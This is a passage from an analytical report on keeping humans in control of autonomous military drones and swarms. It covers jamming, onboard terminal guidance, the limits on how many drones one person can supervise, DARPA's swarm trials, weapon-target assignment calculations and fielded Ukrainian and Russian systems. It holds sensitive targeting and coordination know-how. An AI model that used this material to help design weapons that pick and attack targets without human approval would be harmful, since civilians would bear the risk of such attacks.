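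A slow link makes manual steering impossible well before it makes human approval impossible. CSIS lists signal delays of two to three seconds among the problems of Ukrainian pilots. In that time a truck at 60 km an hour moves 33 to 50 metres, so a pilot who steers by the delayed video is aiming at a place the truck has left. An order to attack that truck, however, still makes sense three seconds later if the drone has kept it in view.

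A drone's designers decide in advance whether it will turn back, land, crash or carry on with an attack when it loses its radio link. If nobody has approved a target yet and the drone turns back, the military loses an opportunity and perhaps the drone. If the drone instead picks a target by itself, its designers have chosen to do without human approval because the link might fail.

### Onboard guidance in the last kilometre

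Ukrainian manufacturers have mostly responded to jamming by automating the steering and leaving the choice of target to the pilot. They do this mainly on FPV ("first-person view") drones, small explosive drones that a pilot flies using live video from the nose camera. According to CSIS, a pilot using the VGI-9, a widely used guidance kit, flies to the area, searches for a target, confirms it by eye and switches on a lock. The kit then tracks the chosen spot and flies the drone into it. While the link lasts, the pilot can still make small adjustments to the drone's course, for instance towards thinner armour.

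Onboard guidance steers the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense (2025). That takes 4 to 40 seconds at an assumed speed of 25 metres a second. A human still approves the strike, but if the link fails after the drone locks onto its target, nobody can call it off during those seconds, even if a bus pulls up beside the target.

The benefit of the guidance is less certain than the published figures suggest. CSIS reports that it raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so that one or two drones can achieve what would otherwise take eight or nine. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers, but they are estimates by people who use or sell the technology, not results from a controlled trial. The same study gives highly skilled pilots a success rate of 30–50%, so for them the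 gain would be closer to a doubling than a fivefold increase.

In 2024, The Christian Science Monitor reported a Ukrainian official's prediction that AI-operated FPV drones could reach hit rates of around 80%, before most of these drones were in circulation. By March 2025 developers were claiming to have achieved 80%, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), which summarises an article in that magazine by the technology writer David Hambling. Michael, the commander of a National Guard drone unit, disagreed. The unit's few tests had been "quite inconclusive" because the system needed a target that stood out from its background, and Michael thought a skilled pilot with good equipment could do as well.

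Michael and the developers could both be right. Hambling also reported that jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach a target. If it stops half, a pilot who hits 80% of the time with a good link would hit 40% of the time overall. Guidance that was no more accurate than this pilot but worked under jamming would double the overall hit rate.

Few drones had AI guidance at first. Ukraine contracted for nearly two million drones in 2024, but Breaking Defense counts only 10,000 that definitely used it. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates its large-scale use on short-range FPV drones to 2025. In 2026 it spread to fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 240 km behind the front. Axe thinks the technology has largely solved the jamming problem. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a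 pilot who goes by Mex says a strike at 20 km on what appeared to be a Russian tank would have failed without AI guidance.

These drones still don't run the whole attack. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer who works on AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard calls the present stage "task-level autonomy". As recently as September, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) concluded that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. But the software is taking on more than steering. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), a Ukrainian ministry describes drones that navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures, then take over for the final approach and analyse live video to identify military equipment. A human still selects the target only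 if that software just locates the target a planner already chose.

A hit rate measures how often drones hit the targets they have locked on to, not whether someone chose the right targets. Better guidance therefore makes a bad approval more dangerous. Suppose a person approves 100 attacks, five of them on the wrong vehicle. At a hit rate of 15%, fewer than one of those five drones would hit on average. At 75%, nearly four would.

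### Fibre-optic drones

Some FPV drones stay connected to their pilots despite jamming because they are controlled through a hair-thin glass fibre that unspools behind them. Russian units, and later Ukrainian ones, have flown large numbers of these drones. Video and commands travel through the fibre as light, so radio noise does not affect them, and the drone gives off no control signal for the enemy to trace. The pilot has clear video all the way to the target and can steer, approve the attack and break it off at the last moment. Anyone who argues that jamming forces a military to let drones pick their own targets therefore has to explain why it could not use fibre-controlled drones instead.

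Fibre-optic control would sometimes not work. The fibre adds weight, snags on trees and can break, and the drone can fly only as far as the spool allows, commonly 10 to 20 km, though some drones carry more. A fibre-guided drone cannot reach the convoys that Axe describes far behind the front. A hundred such drones would also still need about a hundred pilots unless software did most of the flying.

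### How many machines one person can supervise

The number of machines that one person can supervise effectively is the span of control. Robotics researchers estimate it with a formula for what they call fan-out:

*machines per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person must then spend on it. If a drone can fly on its own for four minutes and then needs 20 seconds of attention, a person can attend to 12 other drones while it flies, for a total of 13.

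Measured values have often been far lower. In a search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 1.66, which rose to 2.30 when the robot could make its own plans. By the formula, the robot took up about 60% of a person's time without that ability and 43% with it. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood, who used a version of the formula without the "+1", saw diminishing returns beyond about eight simulated robots. The paper itself also found tasks with no such plateau. Fan-out rises with more autonomy but also with an easier task, so a span of control measured on one job may not hold for another.

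The formula also overestimates how many drones one person can supervise, because it assumes that the drones need attention one after another and that the person switches between them instantly. If the person needs 10 seconds to work out what each drone is doing before the 20 seconds of useful attention begin, the number falls from 13 to 9.

A workload test is more direct for the approval of attacks. The workload is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each review takes. It must stay below 1 for one reviewer, or the queue will grow without limit. If 40 drones each propose a target every five minutes, reviewers receive eight requests a minute. At 20 seconds per review, the workload is about 2.67, so the unit needs at least three reviewers.

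Three reviewers would barely keep up, because requests arrive unevenly. In a standard queueing model, with requests at random moments and review times that vary widely around 20 seconds, a request waits about 48 seconds on average before a reviewer looks at it. A truck at 60 km an hour covers 800 metres in that time. A fourth reviewer cuts the average wait to about 6 seconds, though each reviewer then spends more time idle.

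Twenty seconds is also a short time to review a target. If each review took ten minutes, as it did for the careful reviewer in the earlier example, eight requests a minute would occupy 80 people, or two for every drone. Human approval is possible at this scale, but careful approval may take more people than flying the drones by hand.

Reviewers are a tighter limit here than even a thin radio link. If each request needs one snapshot that takes two seconds to send, eight requests a minute occupy a link like CODE's for 16 seconds, about a quarter of its capacity. Each request would need ten snapshots for the link to be as overloaded as a lone reviewer.

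The total number of drones can overstate the strain on a human reviewer. A drone that destroys itself attacks only once, so 40 of them make at most 40 attacks, and one person could review 40 proposals in a little over 13 minutes. The difficulty comes when all 40 reach the area together. Small battery-powered drones often fly for only 10 to 20 minutes, so the last in the queue may run out of power before anyone has looked at their targets. Faster weapons leave even less time for review. If four missiles approach the ship from the first example at once, a single officer has 5 seconds for each.

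A military can keep large numbers of machines under human control by assigning more people to operate them. According to CSIS, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024 with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, and people steered the machines remotely. Armies want each operator to control more machines partly because they are short of soldiers. Ukraine, which has far fewer soldiers than Russia, wants machines to replace people in combat, and it gains less if every machine still needs its own crew.

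### DARPA's swarm trials

The fullest field evidence on one person supervising many robots comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that held six exercises in mock towns on US military training grounds. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on the last exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and conclude emphatically that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

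The swarm commander worked in a room out of sight of the swarm and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town and the vehicles in it. Small drones and wheeled robots searched the streets and buildings for printed codes that stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and clues. In a typical mission, the swarm scouted the area, located a high-value target and then secured it. Robots and enemies could "neutralise" each other over Bluetooth, and a neutralised robot stayed out of action until it reached a medic.

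The commander gave orders called tactics, such as surveying a building, and a program could pick suitable vehicles nearby. A mission plan prepared in advance grouped many tactics into phases that the commander could start with one signal. On 16 November, with a large group of visitors watching, the commander launched eight tactics within seconds, each for several vehicles. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback in American football, who selects a play and adjusts it slightly.

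Nobody asked the commander to approve each simulated attack. When a robot's camera read a code, software looked up the code's meaning and triggered any required response. The commander was in the loop for the play, but usually not for each robot's action against an individual enemy.

Adams and colleagues measured the workload of two commanders over twelve shifts. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and the surrounding noise, and an algorithm used the readings to estimate workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 estimates, 377 (3.1%) were 60 or higher, which counted as overload. (The paper gives 3.19%, which is the number of overload estimates divided by the number of normal ones.) The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. At the earlier example's rate of eight approval requests a minute, 34 would have arrived in that time.

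The "100" in the title needs qualifying, because in the main measured shifts one commander had 81 to 93 physical vehicles, and the team added 30 to 125 simulated ones. On 16 November, the commander sent out 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander sent out 103 different vehicles in the rest of the shift. Many of these were not active at the same time, because batteries ran down and enemies neutralised some vehicles early.

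Commanders were overloaded less by the number of vehicles than by radio failures and having to pick out vehicles one by one. The longest spell of overload came on 17 November, when the radio network kept failing and the commander struggled to get orders through to 30 simulated vehicles. One commander felt "red lined" on a shift that mixed real and simulated drones, because a wrong choice could have launched a real one near the safety crew. One commander said that whenever they could not rely on the program to allocate vehicles, they were "stuck in the mud" and had no attention left for higher-level tasks.

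Approving targets one by one would be similar work. OFFSET is good evidence that a trained person can direct about a hundred robots through group orders. If anything, it suggests that the same person could not also approve each of their attacks.

The commanders also could not check targets by eye. The team had found live video of little use outdoors at earlier exercises, because the images were poor, bandwidth was short and vehicles often lost contact. The vehicles had no contact at all inside buildings. The printed codes made recognition easy, and Adams and colleagues accept that a system that sometimes misidentified real objects might add to the workload. Position data once fell at least half a minute behind, and the commanders, "flying blind" as one recalled, kept giving orders to vehicles whose locations they did not know.

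Other features of the trials favoured the commanders. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for hours every week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model, even though much of the job was visual. Other people changed the batteries, watched for safety and relayed messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by another OFFSET team, lists five human roles. That team's commander set the objectives but did not directly command the swarm.

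On the last shift of the exercise, two commanders split the town between them, with 140 physical vehicles in the launch area. The team measured one commander's workload, which never reached overload. The other commander felt busier than usual because of the talk in the room and the need to work out whose orders had caused what. A second commander helps most when the two can divide the area cleanly and rarely have to consult each other.

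In *From One to Many* (2024), people supervising a robot swarm found the task harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions, and the researchers suggest that deactivating part of a swarm could ease the strain. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines swarms whose size varies and draws on earlier work on hysteresis, the lingering effect of a busy period after demand has dropped. If that effect holds for people who approve attacks, a reviewer who has just handled a burst of 40 requests may judge the next one less well than the average workload would suggest.

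## How networked weapons share out targets and what an approval step does to this

Fast missiles, jammed links and long queues make human approval difficult even when every weapon acts alone. Coordination adds another difficulty. When four weapons divide four targets among themselves, the best target for each depends on what the other three will attack, so a person who delays or rejects one attack also changes what the other weapons should do. This dependence is the basis of an argument that coordination alone leaves no room for a human, regardless of the number of reviewers or the quality of the radio link.

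### Four interceptors and four drones

Suppose four interceptors defend a base against four attack drones. Each interceptor can reach any drone, can be used only once, and has a 0.7 probability of destroying its target. If every interceptor picks a drone at random, several may go after the same drone while other drones are left alone. Each drone has a probability of 1 − 0.7/4 = 0.825 of surviving any one interceptor, and 0.825⁴, or about 0.46, of surviving all four, so the defence destroys 2.15 drones on average. If each interceptor takes a different drone, the average rises to 4 × 0.7 = 2.8.

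The general version is called the weapon-target assignment problem. In the standard form, which appears in Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, target *j* has a value Vⱼ, and weapon *i* destroys it with a probability pᵢⱼ. The planner assigns weapons to targets so as to make the following sum as small as possible:

*expected surviving value = Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)*

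The product covers only the weapons assigned to target *j*, so it is the chance that they all miss. The sum adds up each target's value multiplied by that chance. If every drone in the example is worth 1, the expected surviving value is 1.2 with the coordinated defence and about 1.85 with the random one.

The values assigned to targets can change which plan is best. Suppose one drone is heading for a fuel depot and counts for 10, while the others count for 1 each. With one interceptor per drone, the expected surviving value is 0.3 × 13 = 3.9. Sending two interceptors at the valuable drone and ignoring one of the others reduces this to 2.5, the lowest possible, but destroys fewer drones on average (2.31 instead of 2.8). Somebody has to decide beforehand how much each kind of target is worth. Clare, Cummings and colleagues write in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned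 Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that planning software for unmanned vehicles typically considers only the variables that its designers identified at the start, with fixed weightings. The plan therefore includes a human judgment, which a designer may have made years earlier.

The example also shows why the value of a shot depends on the other shots. The first interceptor sent at a drone has a 0.7 chance of destroying it, and a second adds only 0.21 to that chance.

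Computers can assign weapons to targets quickly, even though the number of possible assignments grows steeply. It rises from 256 for four interceptors against four drones to more than 10²⁶ for twenty against twenty. The problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. But the methods Pytlak and colleagues tested took 1.4 seconds on average for 400 weapons against 400 targets, and about three minutes for 10,000 against 10,000. For a few dozen weapons, a human review takes far longer than the calculation.

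The example so far has assumed that the defence launches all its interceptors at once. It can often do better by launching in rounds and checking the result of each, which air defenders call shoot-look-shoot. Suppose the four interceptors face only two drones. If they all launch together, two at each drone, 0.18 drones survive on average. If the defence sends one interceptor at each drone, checks the result, and sends the other two at any that survive, the average falls to about 0.09. In about half of cases, the first round destroys both drones and the other two interceptors are not needed.

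Pytlak and colleagues found a gain of similar size in a simulation with 400 weapons, 400 targets and three rounds. The value of the surviving targets fell from about 2,460 to about 1,300. The gain disappeared with 20 weapons against 80 targets, presumably because there was always an untouched target to shoot at and little reason to shoot at an earlier one again. The simulation also assumed that no new targets appeared and that the check after each round was always right. Where reassigning weapons does help, it is because the defence decides again after seeing what happened, and a person might have to approve each new decision.

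### Central planning, auctions and consensus

A group of weapons can divide its targets in several ways. In central planning, every weapon reports its position and condition to one computer, which assigns the targets and sends back orders. Each weapon therefore needs a working two-way connection to that computer. Verbruggen (2019) writes in *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper hosted by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that centralised swarms find good-enough solutions quickly and that their behaviour is easier to plan. However, losing the central computer disables the group, and orders take time to spread.

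In an auction, software on each drone calculates how much the group would gain if that drone took a certain target, and sends the result as a bid. The highest bidder gets the target. The drones have to send their bids to the auctioneer, but they don't need to send their full sensor data. If there is no auctioneer, the drones pass bids around until they all hold the same list of winners, a step engineers call consensus. This requires a path between every pair of drones, through other drones if necessary, and enough time for the messages to reach them all.

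In another, looser method, each drone reacts only to its neighbours, as birds do in a flock. This needs the least communication. According to Verbruggen, it is also the hardest to predict, because engineers can check the program on each drone without learning what the whole group will do.

Auctions can work with very few messages. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed for weapons, which in simulations reached near-optimal assignments within one to three rounds of messages. In cases small enough to check every possible assignment, with at most five targets and three armed platforms, it came very close to the best one after one or two rounds. Every platform waited for the bids of all the others, so one silent platform could hold up the group.

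*Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues, 2026) describes software that excludes drones that fail and go silent. When one of the eight simulated drones fails, the software releases that drone's search areas and auctions them again, which took 13 to 18 seconds on average. When several drones have to confirm a sighting by vote, the software stops counting any that have crashed, so the others don't wait for them indefinitely.

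Lost messages can also cause machines to duplicate or miss tasks. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared six ways of dividing work among simulated robots that had to visit a set of places. When news of a completed visit was lost, another robot could repeat the visit. Two of the methods still produced complete and stable plans in every condition tested, but three others stopped doing so as communication got worse. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) describes an earlier comparison of six auctions, which found that many auctions perform about equally well over a perfect link but degrade in different ways over a bad one. According to *CC-OPI* (2026), if the network splits, drones that are cut off from each other may take on the same task twice or miss an urgent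 one.

How much a group gains from communicating depends on the job. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), Clark, Mudrik and colleagues simulated underwater vehicles searching an area while some were lost to breakdowns or threats. They compared groups by "effective swarm size", which combines the number of vehicles, their speed, sensing range and loss rate, and the size of the area. To cover 20% of the area, groups that could not share data needed about three times the effective size of groups that could. To cover 80%, they needed about ten times.

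That result concerns search data. In another of their simulations, closer to the interceptor example, defending drones chased attackers that had scattered. A program assigned each defender a different attacker when there were enough attackers, and recalculated the assignments at every time step, so a defender could switch targets mid-flight. Clark and colleagues point out that this requires either perfect communication or a complete picture of the scene on every drone. They also cite a live exercise between US military academies, with up to 25 drones a side, in which assigning targets this way improved performance. Their simulations don't include late or lost messages, or human approval.

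### When a person has to approve the plan

Suppose now that the interceptors' software settles on an assignment, sends it to an operator and waits for an answer.

The plan goes out of date while the group waits for approval. Suppose each assignment has a 5% chance of becoming outdated in any ten seconds, because the target turns away, another unit destroys it or the interceptor develops a fault. After a 30-second review, each assignment has about an 86% chance of still holding. The chance that every assignment still holds is 54% for a plan with four assignments, but less than 5% for a plan with twenty. The larger plan is still useful, since about 17 of its 20 assignments hold on average. But by then the software will have produced a better plan, and if that also needs approval, the operator has to start the review again.

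A late command can also do harm. Verbruggen writes that a swarm may take a while to settle after an order, and that the same order can have a different or even opposite effect if it arrives at the wrong moment. For instance, repeated orders to regroup can break up a partly scattered swarm further. Researchers have found that waiting is sometimes better than sending a command, which operators find counterintuitive.

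The operator may also approve only part of the plan. Suppose the plan sends two interceptors at the drone heading for the fuel depot, as in one version of the example, and the operator rejects the second because one seems enough. The second interceptor stays on the ground, and the expected surviving value rises from 2.5 to 4.6. Sending one interceptor at each drone would have given 3.9, but the plan had left another drone alone to free the second interceptor. The same problem arises in the method of Mammadov and colleagues. When their software accepts a bid, it discards any other bid that affects the same target, because it calculated those bids on the assumption that nothing else about the target would change.

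When an operator approves only part of a plan, software can calculate a new one that leaves out the rejected attacks, but the new plan contains attacks the operator has not seen. Either the operator reviews those too, or the original approval has to cover them.

If a message goes missing, members of the group may follow different plans. Suppose the operator approves a revision in which two interceptors swap targets, and only one of them receives it. Both then fly at the same drone, leaving the other drone unattacked. On average the group destroys 2.31 drones instead of 2.8. The same thing can happen without human approval, when messages between the interceptors go missing, but approval adds another message that can be lost, and it often has to travel farther than the rest.

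Jamming is less effective against signals sent over short distances. In the earlier example, a jammer 200 metres from a drone drowned out commands from an operator 10 km away. A signal from another drone 100 metres away would be four times as strong as the jammer's noise. The drones could therefore keep coordinating after they had lost contact with the human.

The interceptors would then have to wait or act without approval. If they wait, all four attack drones reach the base. If they act and can still coordinate, they destroy 2.8 on average. If the jammer has cut the links between them as well, they might do no better than the average of 2.15 from choosing targets at random, although a rule agreed in advance, such as assigning each interceptor a sector of sky, could help.

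The search-and-rescue drones drop any voter that stops responding, a rule meant for crashed drones that would be dangerous in a weapons network. If a military used this rule and counted the human as one voter among several, jamming the human's communications could remove the human from the loop. The weapons could then attack without human approval, even though nobody had decided to allow it.

### Four places for a human decision

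A person can approve each shot, approve the joint plan, set limits in advance or hold a veto. To compare these options, suppose the operator in the first example has 40 seconds before the interceptors must launch. A careful look at one drone takes 20 seconds, and a quick look at the whole plan on a map takes 30. All four drones are worth the same.

| Human decision | Drones destroyed on average | What the operator knows at launch |
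|---|---|---|
| Approves each shot | 1.4 | Two targets in detail |
| Approves the joint plan | Up to 2.8 | All four targets, but only roughly |
| Sets limits in advance | 2.8 | The permitted area and kind of target, but not these four drones |
| Holds a veto and doesn't use it | 2.8 | Two targets in detail, nothing about the other two |

Requiring approval for each shot halves the result in this example, from 2.8 to 1.4, because the operator has time to approve shots at only two drones. A second operator would restore it to 2.8. Adding operators would help less if the software kept reassigning interceptors and every change needed a new approval.

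The effect of an approval step depends on what the person approves. A person can approve a pairing, such as "interceptor 3 may attack drone B", or a target, such as "any interceptor may attack drone B". If the person approves targets, the software can reassign interceptors among the approved drones any number of times without further approval. Verbruggen makes a related distinction between the swarm's autonomy in relation to the human and each machine's autonomy in relation to the group. People could choose every target and still leave the machines some freedom in how to attack.

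Having a person approve targets, rather than each pairing of weapon and target, removes much of the conflict between coordination and human approval. A lost or delayed approval would still hold up an attack, and each new target would need a decision. The person would also know less about the attack. If the weapons carry different warheads, someone who expected a small charge when approving a strike on a truck near a house has not judged what a large one would do there. The approver would have to specify which weapons the approval covers.

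More than a decade ago, *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, reported a Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulation in which one person was asked to approve joint plans for a group of vehicles. The person supervised two unarmed drones, an armed drone and a boat as they looked for moving targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The vehicles divided tasks by auction and consensus. The software offered a better plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, and the person could accept it, change it or keep the old one. The person also had to confirm that a target was hostile and approve every weapon release.

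The researchers compared nine participants with a stand-in who accepted every plan almost at once. The participants changed about 30% of the plans, found up to 50% more targets than the stand-in, and destroyed about as many hostile ones. They were busy 44% of the time, below the 70% at which earlier research found that performance drops.

This is encouraging for human approval, but with large reservations. The nine were the best performers out of 31 participants, chosen because they had followed the instructions to work with the planner. Their advantage came from telling vehicles where to search, not from judging attacks. The armed drone could also follow a hostile target until the order came, so a delay did little harm. The stand-in too had to approve weapon releases, so we can't tell from the experiment what would have happened without that step.

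Operators can also be asked to approve plans too often. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that rapid replanning could overload operators and make the whole system perform worse. The MIT planner could produce a theoretically better plan every ten seconds, and the experimenters held most of them back. A military could also hold plans back, showing the operator a new one only when it is much better than the current plan or includes a new target.

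With limits set in advance, a person decides before launch where, when and what the group may attack, and the software chooses and assigns targets within those limits. This adds no delay during the attack. The group can be less effective if a real threat appears just outside the permitted area, and it can kill people if something that isn't a threat appears inside it.

A person can also set limits by choosing from a "playbook" of tactics, much as the commanders in DARPA's OFFSET trials did. Verbruggen expected this to become the most common way to control swarms in battle, but objected that the tactics reflect what the designers intended rather than what the operator wants. These tactics also leave little room to adapt if the situation changes.

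The only drawback of an unused veto is any time the weapons spend waiting to see whether it will be used. How useful a veto is depends on how much the supervisor can see. Verbruggen reports that operators struggle to tell what state a swarm is in and to predict how it will respond to a command, and that they can't readily watch its members reach a consensus. Some researchers doubt that an operator could reliably abort a mission if a swarm began to behave dangerously.

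A veto can also fail because of how the software divides the work. Suppose the supervisor stops interceptor 3 from attacking drone B because it looks like a civilian aircraft. If the software treats the veto as a breakdown of interceptor 3, it auctions drone B again and sends interceptor 2. To prevent this, the supervisor has to veto the target for the whole group, and the order has to reach every member that might take on drone B.

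### Whether coordination requires removing the human

The case for removing the human is strong when the task is fast and target assignments keep changing. If weapons switch targets every few seconds and a person must approve each switch, the weapons will either miss chances to attack or follow outdated plans. Adding reviewers doesn't fully solve this because the attacks affect one another, so ten people who each approve a few attacks can produce a combined plan that none of those people would have chosen.

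None of these studies measured how much performance a coordinating group loses when a person approves each shot. Pytlak and colleagues, Mammadov and colleagues, and Clark and colleagues left the human out of their simulations, while Cummings and colleagues required approval for every weapon release. The figures in the interceptor example follow from its assumptions. If the same operator had 80 seconds instead of 40, they could approve all four shots.

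Mammadov and colleagues argue that control should be distributed because a central command node is a bottleneck and a single point of failure. This is a good reason not to have one computer calculate every assignment. It is a weaker reason to remove human approval, since a person could approve a list of targets and let the drones divide it among themselves. The person would still be a weak point if every new target had to wait for an answer over one vulnerable link. A military could reduce that risk by letting several people in different places approve targets, but it would then have to prevent them from giving contradictory orders.

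The American objection that many guided weapons allow little supervision may not apply to swarms. Verbruggen argues that swarms should not be judged as munitions, because a swarm can do far more things after launch and its members react to one another, so "some type of control after launch is necessary". This is convincing for a swarm that searches a large area for half an hour, but less so for four interceptors that fly for 20 seconds at drones a person has already approved as targets.

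In the 2019 paper, Verbruggen also questions whether swarms suit urgent tasks, because a swarm needs time to respond to commands and many military tasks require someone to make time-critical decisions. A supporter of autonomy could accept this and conclude that the swarm should make those decisions itself, while a critic could conclude that the military should use something else. The engineering doesn't settle their disagreement, which is about how much control a military may give up for better performance.

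In the paper, Verbruggen relied mostly on laboratory work and expected operational swarms to be decades away. The OFFSET trials two years later showed more human control than the paper might suggest, although the commanders sometimes lost track of their vehicles, which was one of Verbruggen's main worries.

Whether human approval is practical depends largely on how quickly new targets appear, and much less on how often the weapons swap targets. In the interceptor example, the same four drones are attacking throughout, so a person can approve them as targets once and let the software reassign interceptors every second. Approval is harder when a group of weapons keeps finding new objects near civilians, each visible for only a few seconds. Waiting for approval would lose the most chances to attack there, but a mistaken attack would also be more likely than over open sea.

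## What fielded systems leave to humans now

In most Russian and Ukrainian drone attacks that involve AI, a person still chooses the target. As of December 2026, the best-documented exceptions are two kinds of Russian drone whose software appears to make the final choice. Nearly all the evidence about them comes from Ukraine.

News reports often obscure what humans still do, because journalists use the word "autonomous" for several different abilities. It can mean that a drone finds its way without a pilot, for example by comparing the ground below with stored photographs, that drones divide the work among themselves, or that a drone's software decides which vehicle, building or person to attack.

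A weapon may navigate, choose targets or coordinate with other weapons without human help, and it can have one of these abilities without the others. A cruise missile navigates alone to a building that a planner picked days earlier. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars, chooses which radar to hit without coordinating with other drones. Of the three abilities, only choosing targets takes the decision about a particular target away from people. Navigating alone can still weaken human control, because a drone that needs no radio link may carry no radio, and then nobody can call it back.

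### Drones that steer themselves

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with small quadcopters that its agents had smuggled near the bases in trucks. The Ukrainian government said it used 117 drones and 117 operators. According to Just Security, the operators picked the final target groups by hand on their screens. The drones could adjust their course if the radio link failed, and their software could identify and rank targets that the camera picked up.

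Public sources don't show how many of the drones lost their link, or whether the software ever chose between two aircraft in a group that an operator had marked. On a military airfield, leaving that choice to the software made little difference, because parked bombers stay where the operator saw them and a wrong pick would probably have been another military aircraft. The same software would need much closer supervision if a military used it to attack trucks on a public road.

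RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from a British defence institute, calls the raid "swarm-like". It wasn't a swarm in the strict sense, because each drone had its own operator and there is no public sign that the drones shared data. People use the word even more loosely for other attacks. In *Drone Swarms* (2026), Militarnyi complains that large Russian attacks with Shahed drones are "routinely described as swarms".

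The phrase "autonomous targeting" causes similar confusion, because it suggests that weapons pick their own targets. Germany is paying for 50,000 FPV drones for Ukraine, and *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine* (Chiu, 2026) describes their software, from the US company Auterion, as autonomous targeting software. But until this summer the two armies had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The size of such an order therefore shows how common automatic steering has become, but is little evidence of how often software chooses the target.

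### Swarmer's small groups

Swarmer, a company with staff in Ukraine, Poland and Estonia, sells software that lets drones from different manufacturers work as a group. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes how Ukrainian units use it. According to the summary, a typical group has a crew of three (a planner, a navigator and an operator) and only three drones: one for reconnaissance and two bombers that may each carry up to 25 small bombs.

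The operator sets a zone in which the drone group looks for enemy positions. The reconnaissance drone sends back video with possible targets marked on it, and the operator orders a strike. The software then uses each bomber's distance to the target, battery level and remaining bombs to work out which one should attack and when. The bombers keep attacking until they detect that the target is destroyed.

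A person selects the target and approves the attack, and the software assigns the weapons. But a single order may cover up to 50 bombs, and the software decides when to stop. If it fails to recognise that a dugout has been destroyed, the bombers may keep attacking people who are wounded or trying to surrender.

The operator can abort a mission but can transmit only once a minute, to limit the effect of jamming. If the operator sees a problem at a random moment, they must wait 30 seconds on average, and up to a minute, to send the order. A bomber flying at an assumed 15 metres a second covers 450 metres in 30 seconds, which may be the rest of the way to the target.

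In an interview summarised in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026), Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said that an operator can step in when something goes wrong with one drone, but that with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". This seems to contradict the abort command. Most likely, an operator can call off the whole mission but can't correct a particular drone during it. Kupriienko's answer is to design the software to handle failures itself, which makes testing before the flight more important.

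It is hard to tell how common swarming is. Swarmer claims more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, a figure DroneXL (2026) traces to the company's share prospectus. Companies can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, so the figure deserves more trust than an advertisement. But it counts missions that used the software, which were not necessarily coordinated attacks. Kupriienko told an interviewer that cooperative autonomy had not yet become widespread. RUSI says swarms have not been used "on any meaningful scale" on Ukraine's battlefields, while *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls them a battlefield staple. The disagreement is partly about whether three drones that share out bombing runs count as a swarm.

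Swarmer's published maximum is a poor guide to what it has fielded. The company designed its software for up to 690 drones, but when The Wall Street Journal reported on it, the largest successful test had involved 25 and the company was preparing one with 100. By May 2026, Swarmer had spent six or seven months trying to bring groups of ten or more FPV drones into operational use.

Those larger groups may leave less to the operator. Kupriienko describes a task in which ten drones go to an area with tanks or electronic-warfare systems "somewhere" in it, then find and strike them. Kupriienko compares this to a "kill box", NATO's term for an area that commanders have cleared for attack, and says the person who assigns the task must make sure that no civilians are inside, as with rocket artillery. In Kupriienko's view, the drones don't decide what to do, because they work within priorities that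 people set.

A person chooses the mission's area and the type of vehicle to attack, but the software picks the individual vehicles, so under the Pentagon's definition this would be an autonomous weapon. An artillery rocket lands within a minute or two of the order, while drones may search for much longer, which gives a civilian car more time to drive into the area after someone has checked it.

### The V2U

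Russia's V2U is a propeller-driven, one-way attack drone with a 2.9 kg warhead. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known combat use to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. By mid-May, Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who works closely with the military and has inspected recovered drones. That is roughly 900 to 1,500 a month, far fewer than the number of FPV drones but more than a laboratory trial would use.

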